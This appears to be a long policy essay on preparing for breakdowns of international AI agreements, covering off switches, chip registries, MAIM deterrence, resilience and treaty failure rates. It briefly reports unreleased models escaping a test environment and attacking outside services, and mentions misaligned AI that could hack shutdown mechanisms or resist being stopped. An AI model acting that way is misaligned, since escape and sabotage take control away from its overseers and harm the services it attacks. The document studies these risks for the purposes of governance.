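An AI draft would also become outdated faster than one about refrigerants. The first HFC proposals were made in 2009, seven years before the Kigali Amendment was adopted. If the compute needed to reach a given AI capability halved every year, a limit on training compute would be 128 times looser in effect after the same delay. Drafters can avoid some of this by leaving the number blank and specifying who will set it.

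The political questions are harder to postpone. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments could draft a treaty early and leave disputes over enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until it enters into force. This would make drafting easier, but those are the disputes that have held up an AI treaty so far, and ministers would have to settle them during an emergency. A draft that specifies who may inspect a data centre, even with two rival versions of the clause in brackets, would save more time than one that omits the subject.

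### An off switch that nobody has to press yet

A treaty can stop a training run only if somebody knows where the chips are, has the legal power to order a shutdown, and can tell whether the owner has obeyed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, calls this technical, legal and institutional capacity an "Off Switch". A legitimate authority such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states could use it to halt dangerous AI work worldwide, for decades if necessary.

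MIRI favours a halt, but most governments don't want one, so its team asks them to build an off switch first and decide later whether to use it. Someone who doubts that AI could cause human extinction might still want a way to shut down a system that was helping terrorists. The switch would have several levels, from stopping one dangerous project, to a pause of months or years, to a long moratorium.

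The agenda is mostly a list of about 400 research questions and has no detailed design for the switch. Its questions about the switch include who should control it, how many false alarms are acceptable, and which parts need the most lead time. It also asks whether the American president could halt AI development tomorrow if he wanted to. Events in 2026 provided a small part of the answer. Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models stopped for several weeks so that the company could comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). In both cases the government affected who could use a finished model, but neither case shows that it could stop a company from training the next one, let alone stop a company in China.

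A few weeks later, AI companies' staff asked for something similar. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 had signed by August. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done largely by AI systems. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't ask anyone to stop or pause now. Its signatories want "the option to buy time", as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)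 describes why companies can't create that option individually, since no lab can risk slowing down alone.

The tools needed for "pacing" depend on what governments mean by it. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, it means controlling when developers build AI systems above a given level of capability. For that, regulators mainly need good tests and a way to enforce the result. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that assessed the letter in August, would instead set thresholds for risky kinds of automated research. When a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety work, defence or serving customers. For this, regulators need to see what a company's chips are doing from day to day, which is much harder.

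### What there is to keep

Between them these proposals call for eight kinds of material. Some exist already and others are barely prototypes.

| Item | Who holds it | How it decays | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft legal texts | Research groups such as MIRI | Limits and definitions go out of date | Yearly revision, practice negotiations |
| Chip registry | Nobody has a full one; chipmakers hold sales records | Resale, smuggling and scrapping | A report for every transfer, spot counts |
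| Verification devices | A few small research teams | New chips and new ways to cheat | Tests on each generation of chips |
| Test suites | National institutes, companies, outside testers | Models outgrow them; answers leak | New questions, kept secret |
| Incident records | Mostly the companies | Firms delete logs and staff leave | A duty to report, copies kept outside the firm |
| Safety research | Published papers and company files | Model designs change | Repeating key experiments on new models |
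| Inspectors and evaluators | National institutes, outside testers | Companies hire them; skills fade | Salaries, real work, exercises |
| Contact channels | Governments and expert networks | Officials change jobs | Regular meetings and test calls |

Legal texts are in the best condition. A government could start from the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, and a small team could update it in a few months.

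By contrast, nobody can reconstruct a chip registry afterwards. The Institute for Progress wants chipmakers to track their customers and share the information with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency for export controls. It also supports a bill that would require AI chips to report their location. If one chip in ten moved each year without a record, the registry would be correct for only 73 per cent of the original chips after three years. The missing chips would probably include a disproportionate share of those that people were deliberately hiding.

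Verification devices need the most work. Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification, and that none of the technology is mature. Researchers are trying, for example, to infer from a data centre's power use whether it is training a model, or to re-run small samples of a computation to check what the owner declared. Hardware is a bottleneck, since a single rack-scale system can cost over $3 million and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions.

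Fist and colleagues propose a consortium of government, industry and charitable funders to pay for such clusters, and eventually for a pilot data centre whose owner can prove what the centre is doing without revealing trade secrets. They also propose a contest in which each team would get a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught and for catching another team breaking one. This seems a better test than a demonstration by the device's inventor, and the teams would gain some practice as inspectors.

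Their precedent is Project Vela, in which an American defence research agency developed ways to detect nuclear explosions. It began in 1959, four years before the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The first pair of satellites went up in October 1963, the month the treaty took effect.

Test suites become outdated even if nobody changes them. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time of AI cyber capabilities at about five months. Whatever exactly that measures, two years at that rate would mean a roughly 28-fold increase in capability. An evaluator would learn almost nothing at the end of such a lapse from a hacking test that was difficult at the start. One reason to keep the evaluators together, rather than archive their questions, is that they can write new tests.

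The United States has such a team in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Institute for Progress wants it to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, or about $457,000 per person including computers and overheads. Some of the staff would work inside AI companies, which should keep their knowledge current but would also put them in contact with companies that might hire them away.

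Incident records could settle the argument about what went wrong in a crisis, and so affect how people frame it. Governments could not agree on the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19, and the dispute damaged what followed. Under SB 53, California's emergency-services office receives reports of serious AI incidents. A federal bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, including incidents with models they use only internally. But a short report won't help an investigator much three years later unless someone also kept the logs.

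Safety research is easier to preserve than most items on the list, because published papers remain available. But a technique for spotting trouble in a model's written reasoning is of little use if developers have meanwhile switched to neuralese, which people can't read. Someone has to keep testing the old techniques on new models, which requires access that companies may not grant during a lapse in governance.

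Contact channels are cheap and easy to neglect. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and operators have tested it hourly so that both sides know it works. Wilkinson and colleagues propose adding networks of technical experts, who can often keep talking when diplomats can't. The Institute for Progress wants American officials to use the new dialogue with China to draft joint risk guidelines and prepare verification measures. If the dialogue then broke down, a document with both sides' comments would remain.

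These lead times partly answer MIRI's question about what to build well in advance. Officials could revise a draft treaty during a crisis, but they could not train an inspectorate, design a chip that a state can't tamper with, or find out where a million chips had been for the past three years. So the early money should go to devices, registries and people. Draft treaties attract more attention, but they cost little and can wait longer.

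### Who pays for a spare regime

Capacity that nobody uses tends to lose its funding. The US stockpile of medical supplies distributed most of its N95 respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and had largely not replaced them when COVID-19 arrived. Inspectors with no agreement to enforce would be even easier to cut, because voters are less familiar with them than with respirators. Ten years of CAISI at the proposed budget would cost $840 million, and if no disaster had happened by then, critics could cite that as a reason to stop funding it.

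Fist and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing measures that have other uses. Officials can use a chip registry to catch smugglers, and evaluators can warn banks and power companies about new hacking abilities. Verification devices could let a company prove to customers how it handles their data. None of these uses depends on a treaty, so the measures should keep their funding if a treaty collapses.

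The drawback is that people maintain only what they use. An export-control office wants to know which chips reach China, and has little reason to track those that an American company moves between two American sites. An agreement with China would require tracking both. A government that relies on everyday uses should therefore check regularly whether the capacity still fits the agreement it is meant to restore. A yearly exercise in which officials try to count a sample of domestic chips would be enough, and any gaps it revealed would be embarrassing enough to get attention.

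### Who gets to use the powers

A government that can halt dangerous AI work can also halt its critics' AI work or exempt its friends' work. MIRI's team admits that an off switch could serve authoritarian ends, but argues that a switch jointly controlled by several countries, with the same duties for all, is less dangerous than one country winning the AI race and dictating terms to the rest. That comparison is fair for the end states, but the agenda also raises the possibility of starting with a purely American version, which would lack the multilateral safeguards until other countries joined.

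Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers that take effect only when specified conditions are met, under judicial limits and strict transparency. Fist and colleagues reject any measure likely to concentrate power in a few companies. Such limits would slow the response somewhat, but they might still be an improvement. In an emergency, an unprepared government may stretch whatever powers it has, as the use of export controls on AI models suggests, and those powers come with few rules about when to stop.

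It also helps to separate the items in the inventory by how dangerous they are. A test suite or a contact channel doesn't give anyone the power to close a company. A registry is more sensitive because an attacker could use it to find the chips, and a remote shutdown mechanism is the most dangerous. MIRI's team asks how to protect that mechanism from human hackers and from a misaligned AI that wants to switch off its rivals. Governments could build knowledge and skills freely while keeping shutdown powers few and hard to use.

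### When the crisis is the wrong kind

Ready-made texts also make it easier to pass bad rules. Whatever the merits of the USA PATRIOT Act, Congress passed it within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks, partly because officials already had a list of surveillance powers they wanted. After an AI disaster, the quickest draft might come from a company that wants to shut out competitors. Or an angry legislature might ban new data centres. The Institute for Progress fears such a ban because it would also block useful and defensive work.

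This is mostly an argument for better drafts. If legislators are going to adopt a text because it is ready, people who have thought about the problem should have one ready too. They should prepare several, for different kinds of crisis, since a limit on training runs would be a poor response to a bank collapse caused by existing models. A rule adopted in haste should also expire unless legislators renew it, even though a permanent rule would be more likely to survive.

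Preparation does least to answer the objection that a crisis may come too late. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports an expert workshop's warning that highly automated AI research could bring a "major strategic surprise". The first unmistakable disaster might then be impossible to recover from. MIRI's team says that if people press the switch too late, humanity loses. It therefore wants governments to agree on warning signs in advance, act on forecasts, and see harmless demonstrations of what dangerous systems can do. This would help, but it partly gives up the original idea, because a government that would act on a forecast doesn't need a crisis to persuade it. Wilkinson and colleagues, who call their own approach "second-best", started from the judgement that today's governments do need one.

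Smaller incidents might make an agreement possible in time. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Scher and colleagues' completed draft agreement had been public for months, and the employees' letter appeared by the end of July. Governments did not take up the draft. In September, the White House and the companies instead signed the one-page voluntary Accord. Perhaps the incident was too small, or perhaps it lacked the shared harm that Wilkinson and colleagues look for, since it hit a few companies rather than every major power.

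## Relying on deterrence and resilience when no agreement holds

Draft treaties and trained inspectors are useful once governments want rules again. That may take years, and developers will probably keep building AI in the meantime. Some authors have asked how states could get through that period without agreed rules. One answer is deterrence, where states threaten to wreck a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. Another is resilience, which means preparing a country to withstand damage, including damage from its own emergency measures.

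### Sabotage in place of rules

The best-known plan for deterrence comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would sabotage the project, perhaps by covertly spoiling a training run and, as a last resort, by destroying data centres. Since every government can foresee this, the threat should deter them all from trying. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM).

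MAIM can exist without an agreement, unlike MACD, which governments would agree to in advance. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, calls much the same situation "Threat of Sabotage" and treats it as a possible default. If the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted collapsed, roughly this situation would remain, with the Protective Actions of Article XII but not the articles that define when to use them.

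A state practising MAIM would strike first, before the superintelligence existed, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can work even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage. They want the threat to hold off a race for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify, so they are in effect proposing a way through a lapse.

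### Which conditions outlast cooperation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't think threats alone would be stable. They want governments to make clear how they would escalate in response to particular activities, to put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people, and to let rivals see what goes on inside them. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that others see it as hostile. All of this is easier to arrange while governments still cooperate, so it matters how much of it would last after they stopped.

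Remote siting would probably last longest, because data centres already built in places like deserts would stay there. But a government that expects sabotage has good reason to build its next data centre where an enemy would hesitate to attack, such as in a city.

An understanding about escalation can also outlive an agreement for a while, because officials remember what the other side threatened to do. But it becomes outdated as the technology changes, just as a compute threshold does, and governments that no longer talk can't update it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a government can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. This is risky because the rival may mistake the warning for the start of a larger attack.

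Transparency depends on the owner's consent, so it could end within days. Spies would then have to do the inspectors' work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang allow. A satellite can show how big a data centre is, but not whether the people inside have found a better training method. The old regime's records would help, because a rival would at least know where to look if inspectors had counted the chips until the month before. In the invented case with the two-year gap, the rival would start with 50,000 chips unaccounted for.

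Limiting how well AI projects are protected is the hardest condition to keep, because companies have good reasons to guard their systems against thieves and terrorists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, warns that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will be left to deter rivals, and the situation will become dangerously unstable.

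Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while the more stable forms include verification. A breakdown in agreements therefore tends to leave states with the less stable forms.

### Would the threat stop anyone?

The main published criticism comes from researchers at the American think tank RAND. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates an argument he made earlier with two colleagues. They don't find the threat credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also argue that neither would know when to strike, because AI progress has no obvious threshold and spies would give an unreliable picture of it. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike. Each side would watch the other almost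 obsessively, in what the three called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

They also argued that a state gives up about as much by stopping as it would lose through sabotage, since its AI programme ends either way. Let *V* be what a racing state gains if it succeeds, *q* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *C* any further harm that the sabotage does. Racing is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*) × *V* > *q* × *C*

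If sabotage does no harm beyond stopping the AI programme (*C* = 0), racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If the further harm is half the value of winning the race (*C* = *V*/2), racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage passes two thirds. On this reasoning, the threat deters reliably only if the attack would damage more than the AI programme, which also makes the attack more likely to start a war.

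Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, which in effect lowers *V*. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would also have proof of its intentions and could justify harsher measures, which raises *C*. Even a state determined to race might choose safer methods if its rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones, especially AI research with no humans involved.

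Proponents of deterrence argue that it often works without precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly where the line is, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This shows that restraint can accompany a vague threat, but not that the threat caused it. The comparison with AI is also weak because everyone notices when a power grid fails, whereas a company could hand over a little more of its research to AI every month without any single month seeming to justify an attack.

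MAIM's defenders also say that critics' complaints are often about the race itself. They argue that rivals would spy on and misjudge each other with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation would make this less dangerous. The argument is convincing if the alternative is a race with no structure, but less so against Mazarr, who doubts that there will be a sudden leap to superintelligence. He expects many small and uneven advances, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the other. If he's right, teaching both governments to watch for such a moment would add to the danger.

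MIRI's David Abecassis has nearly the opposite worry, that AI might progress too fast for deterrence to work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that deterrence assumes there is some level of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. Abecassis thinks fully autonomous AI research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. That would be less reassuring if chips had piled up during a long agreement that then collapsed, because, as Davidson warns, the stockpile could make progress faster.

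Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates the chance that deterrence would work, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. It gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If so, it gives a 60 per cent chance that China will do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, it gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are one researcher's judgements, but if they're roughly right, a government shouldn't count on sabotage to hold back a race until an agreement is restored.

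### What sabotage does to the next agreement

Six months would help governments that already had a draft treaty and working inspectors, but would be of little use to those starting from nothing. It matters at least as much whether threatening each other would make rivals more willing to sign. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would. Governments won't hurry to open their data centres without a strong reason, and wary ones won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop cheating. The threat of sabotage could provide both the reason and the means. Delaney likewise expects both sides to want verification, because without it each would be tempted to defect first.

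Governments may want inspections but be unable to arrange them. Inspectors need a list of data centres with their locations, chips and power supplies, which a saboteur would also need. A government that has just lost a training run to foreign hackers will suspect that foreign inspectors are there to plan the next attack.

Whether states can still negotiate after sabotage probably depends on how far it has gone. Leaders can keep a ruined training run secret and negotiate as though it had never happened. After a missile strike on their own territory, they would struggle to justify letting the attacker's inspectors visit the remaining data centres.

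Preparing for or against deterrence could also affect later inspections. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should want remote data centres with less than the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see inside and sabotage them without killing many people. Those who prefer the race should want hardened data centres and training spread over many sites, which would leave a restored regime with many more places to inspect. Delaney recommends research on verification in either case.

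### Resilience as an alternative to threats

Under Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and invest enough in AI that neither fell decisively behind. Most importantly, the United States would prepare its infrastructure and population to keep going through disruption. The United States could do most of this alone after an agreement lapsed. It could even make the promise alone, as a doctrine, although Mazarr admits there is too little trust for promises to be enough.

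*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War and recommends resilience. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AGI race takes and to keep long-term options open, rather than to win the race or slow it. Another RAND paper argues that a country could lose the sprint to advanced AI and still pull ahead later if it coped better with the damage. A government that believed this would have less reason to panic about coming second, and perhaps less reason to refuse a new agreement.

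But resilience as Mazarr describes it includes hiding, dispersing and hardening data centres. This would remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on, so a government can't fully pursue both strategies. It would also make any return to rules harder, since inspectors would have to find equipment that its owners had spent years concealing.

### Making a shutdown bearable

Stocks of food and medicine don't have that drawback, and they could affect whether a government uses its emergency powers at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts by severity the measures that could be taken once AI systems are operating outside anyone's control. The mildest disrupt no more than a single data centre. Stronger ones restrict computing and networks much more widely. The most extreme shut down power and production, which could cut off food, water and medical care for billions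 of people.

He argues that a government should use a measure only if the incident would do more harm than the measure itself. So leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know people can live through it. Suppose an escaped system would do 100 units of harm if it were as dangerous as it looked, and a shutdown would prevent all of this but do 60 units of harm itself. A leader weighing the two harms would act only if at least 60 per cent sure of the danger. If backup power and stored food cut the harm from the shutdown to 10 units, being 10 per cent sure would be enough.

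This seems right, but leaders who act on a 10 per cent suspicion will usually be wrong. Gruetzemacher requires very high confidence before the most extreme measures, and concedes that leaders may not be able to get it quickly. For accidents, where no AI system is resisting attempts to stop it, he prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. They act early and are easy to reset.

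He thinks resilience is more politically tractable than a pause in AI development. That may be optimistic, because by his own account researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe and no state has acted on their findings. He also doesn't work out how countries would coordinate, although he expects a serious incident to cross borders. If one country shut down its data centres and its neighbour refused, copies of the system could keep running in the neighbour's. During a lapse in governance, the two countries might have no agreed way to settle that dispute.

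Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery by whether government continues and people keep the ability to change course, as well as by how fast services return. This matters for reinstatement because a country that got its electricity back but lost its courts and legislature would have nobody with the authority to restore the rules.

### Companies that plan only for success

AI companies' safety policies show a similar lack of preparation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the policies assume prevention will work. Those he discusses, from 2023 to 2025, specify which dangerous capabilities should make a company tighten its safeguards or hold back a model. He finds no clear triggers or procedures for a model that copies itself out of the company's computers but fails to improve itself, or for a cyberattack that ends up disabling safety measures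 in biological laboratories. He calls this the "robustness gap". The policies control one company's decisions well but adapt poorly when something goes wrong outside the company.

Mengesha does find one provision for failure elsewhere. Anthropic noted that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without them. He objects that this relaxes a commitment without reducing the harm. The provision could also help a breakdown spread from one company's rules to the next.

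He would have companies disclose what would trigger a decision and how they would decide what to do, and add triggers based on harm to society. The plans would go into a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority might then discover that two AI companies were relying on the same cloud provider to cut off a dangerous system, while the provider was planning to wait for a court order.

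Part of his case rests on experiments in which people had to invest together to avert a climate catastrophe. When they were unsure where the danger point was, investment collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. This counts slightly against Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of vague thresholds, though paying into a common fund is different from heeding a threat.

A basic registry would need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. One country could start it alone, so it could outlast an international agreement. The stronger version adds bonds that companies would forfeit if they failed to act, and preference in public procurement for companies with good plans. Both additions need an authority with some power, and there may be none during a lapse. Mengesha recognises that companies might file detailed plans they had no ability or intention to carry out,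 though exercises would expose some of these plans.

### Coping too well

Preparing for failure could weaken the demand for rules. Wilkinson and colleagues expect governments to adopt strict rules after a shock that makes inaction damaging. If preparation keeps hospitals open and shops stocked, the shock is smaller, and opponents can argue that the country manages well enough without rules.

Leaving people exposed so that they'll support a treaty would be indefensible, and it might not work. Mengesha wants institutions to learn from exercises as well as disasters, and thinks nobody should choose to wait for a disaster. Governments could also investigate incidents that did little damage as thoroughly as those that did a lot, which would keep some of the pressure for rules without the casualties.

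Some attacks may do their damage before any defence can work. If infections from an engineered virus doubled every four days, they would grow about a thousandfold in 40 days, and a vaccine would probably take longer than that. Mazarr reports that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim AI generally favours attackers. Gruetzemacher accepts that some losses of control could happen faster than humans make decisions. A country that had coped well with several smaller incidents might be especially slow to recognise this danger.

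Gruetzemacher would try to rule out the worst cases beforehand, for example by keeping physical shutdown controls at power plants and monitoring equipment people could use to make dangerous pathogens. Power companies could install the controls without an AI agreement. But monitoring laboratory equipment requires rules and someone to enforce them, so both would have to remain in place after an agreement lapsed.

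## How likely breakdown is, and which AI rules have already lapsed

Spare inspectors, exposed data centres and stores of food cost money whether or not an agreement fails, so how much a government should spend on them depends on how likely the agreement is to fail. No binding international limit on frontier AI has existed, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a failure rate. The available figures are guesses, and Plan A gives the most specific ones.

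A supplement to *AI 2040* on "deal decline" gives one author's estimate of a roughly 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown will break down or degrade significantly in its first ten years. Another member of the team estimates a chance of around 20 per cent that a covert project will overtake the other parties in that time, or come close enough to force them to act. If the two risks were independent, the slowdown would have about a 40 per cent chance of avoiding both.

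These are personal judgements, and "degrade significantly" is vague. If inspectors lost access to a tenth of the data centres, some people would call that significant and others wouldn't. Fifty per cent is a high figure for a team to give for its own plan, though it also helps the team argue against a longer halt, which would have more time to fail.

The person who gave the 20 per cent estimate has also guessed the chance of a "great future" under different policies: 95 per cent after ten years of Plan A carried out well, 50 per cent after ten years of a crude slowdown that only caps compute, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. Suppose the first two figures describe slowdowns that hold, and that half of all slowdowns break down. If a breakdown ruined every chance of a great future, the crude slowdown would give a 25 per cent chance, only 5 points better than no slowdown. If preparations ensured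 that a breakdown left the world no worse off than if it had never slowed down, the chance would be 35 per cent, tripling the policy's benefit to 15 points. Under Plan A, the same preparations would raise the chance from 47.5 to 57.5 per cent, but the plan looks worthwhile even without them.

### How much a covert project could hide

A third member of the team gives a median estimate of about 0.5 per cent for the share of the world's compute that a competent Chinese covert project could divert. The team thinks an American project could probably divert about as much, but has studied that case less closely. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, put about 99 per cent of AI compute in large data centres that owners could declare. That is close to the figure in Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan, in which 98.5 per cent of existing chips are traceable. The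 missing chips would have many different owners, so it is plausible that one government could gather only a third or half of them.

In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so 0.5 per cent is still about a million. At the rates Scher and colleagues used, a million H100s would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in just over a day.

The 20 per cent estimate is lower than this might suggest because the open projects would have far more chips, and because neither government might try to cheat. One commenter on *AI 2040* thinks both would be too afraid of AI to cheat. Another replies that fear only affects where the parties set the limit, and that each could still gain an advantage by going slightly past it, however low it was. The first commenter answers that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them.

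The source of the 20 per cent figure considers open breakdown a bigger risk overall than a covert project that wins. It estimates that a covert win would lead to outcomes about 1.3 times as bad, but that open breakdown is two and a half times as likely.

### From ten years to thirty

If an agreement has a 50 per cent chance of failing within ten years, and the risk is the same every year, that risk is about 6.7 per cent a year. The agreement would then have a 25 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and a 12.5 per cent chance of lasting 30. During each four-year American presidential term, it would have a 24 per cent chance of failing. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so on these figures they should expect to need Article XII, or whatever replaces it.

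The commenter on *AI 2040* who would dismantle the chip industry imagines a much longer pause, lasting a century, after which the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. At a yearly risk of 6.7 per cent, an agreement has about one chance in a thousand of lasting that long. Even odds would require a yearly risk below 0.7 per cent. The commenter's plan doesn't need a single agreement to last the whole century, however, because governments could revive a failed one while the chip factories were still being rebuilt.

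Agreements differ, and the weak ones fail first, so there is good reason to doubt the simplest assumption, a constant failure rate. Suppose half of all possible agreements are fragile, with a 14 per cent chance of failing each year, and half are sturdy, with a 2.5 per cent chance. About half of the whole group would fail within ten years, the same as under the constant rate. But most of the survivors would be sturdy, so about 24 per cent of the original group would last 30 years, compared with 12.5 per cent under the constant rate.

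The risk of breakdown could also rise with time. A country that buys its best chips abroad would lose its supply if it broke the deal, but that threat would no longer deter a country that could make them at home, as China is trying to do. If compute accumulates under the agreement, countries would also have more to gain by defecting. The politicians who signed out of fear will eventually retire, and their successors may be less afraid.

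### How often international organisations end

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23. She counts an organisation as defunct if it has merged with another, if a successor has replaced it, if its members have dissolved it or let its treaty expire, or if it has shown no activity for ten years.

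Only 47 of the 561 died within ten years of their founding. That is about 8 per cent, or 0.9 per cent a year, compared with the 50 per cent that the Plan A author expects for an AI slowdown. The table shows the chance that an agreement or organisation would still exist after a given time under each assumption:

| Years | Same 6.7% risk every year | Half fragile, half sturdy | Death rate of young organisations (0.9%) |
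|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 92% |
| 20 | 25% | 33% | 84% |
| 30 | 12.5% | 24% | 77% |

After their first decade, the real organisations did somewhat worse than the figures in the last column. About 111, a fifth of the total, had died within 20 years, and some of the youngest were not yet 20 years old when the count ended. So there is no sign here that an organisation becomes safe after its first ten years.

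The risk also changed with world politics. In the 1940s, 29 per cent of existing organisations died, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s and 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. In a later study, *What kills international organisations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that external shocks are a leading immediate cause of death. This variation is probably the best reason not to assume that an AI agreement would face a constant risk of collapse. The risk might be 1 or 2 per cent a year while relations between Washington and Beijing were calm, but most of the agreement's lifetime risk might fall in a single month of crisis over Taiwan.

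A deal between the United States and China would also resemble the kinds of organisation that died most often. Security organisations had the highest death rate, at least if an organisation with a successor counts as a survivor, and technical and scientific ones had one of the lowest. Organisations with many members lasted longer, although this may be partly because successful organisations attract members. European bodies were about seven times as likely to die as global ones. (The count leaves out organisations with only two member states, so it has no direct equivalent of a purely US-Chinese inspectorate.)

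Withdrawals are more dangerous in a small organisation. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* found that an organisation's risk of dying increases with the share of members that leave, and in a two-country deal one departure removes half the members. More encouragingly, it also found that regional powers that leave often return, frequently after reforms. They can return only if the organisation still exists, which is an argument for giving an AI inspectorate more than two members and some scientific work that everyone wants. Nobody can be sure that this would make it last longer, as technical organisations may survive longer simply because they deal with less contentious subjects.

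Counting every organisation that still exists on paper as a survivor also overstates how many still work. Of the 218 organisations that died, 22 per cent faded away without anyone formally closing them, and only four ended because a treaty expired. Julia Gray, another political scientist, found that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning, and she calls those that exist mostly in name "zombies". One of them, the Arab Maghreb Union, stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed in 2012.

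Rules can stop working even earlier, without anyone outside noticing. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University reviewed 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021. The strictest have an independent body check what states do, while others rely on states to report on themselves or only let them raise concerns with one another. Forty per cent of the regulated weapons have no oversight. A state could have broken the rules on those weapons for years without the treaty being counted as failed. The organisations' death rate is therefore closer to a lower limit on how often rules break down than to an estimate of it, and the true rate for an AI agreement could well be several times higher.

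### How a treaty might fail inside China

A treaty could fail even in a country whose leaders still supported it, although most discussion of breakdown is about governments that decide to leave. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would forbid the most powerful AI systems for 20 years. It relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", who could close projects and even dissolve companies. China has no regulators with that independence. In 2020, for example, its securities regulator blocked the share sale of the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, after the founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation and alarmed the central authorities.

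Local officials would be another weak point, since they gain from growth, investment and the prestige of a famous AI company. When Beijing ordered cuts in air pollution from 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspectors. Provincial officials might similarly warn a favored AI company before inspections or omit damaging findings from its safety report.

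The company might also deceive everyone, including those friends. It could train several pieces of a model separately, each below the compute threshold and some on smuggled chips, and then combine them. The regulator would see a set of compliant documents. The combined system's weights would already exist by the time anyone noticed what it could do.

China's civil nuclear industry suggests that regulators may not need to be independent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sites there together with Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries, and by most accounts the industry is well regulated. The foreign inspectors partly make up for the Chinese regulators' lack of distance from local politics. Inspecting AI would be harder because models, unlike reactors, can be copied, but a treaty could at least require joint visits by central government and foreign officials from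 the start.

The American government is just as capable of letting rules fail, and it now seems more inclined to. According to Chatham House, it prefers to shield its AI industry from any regulation.

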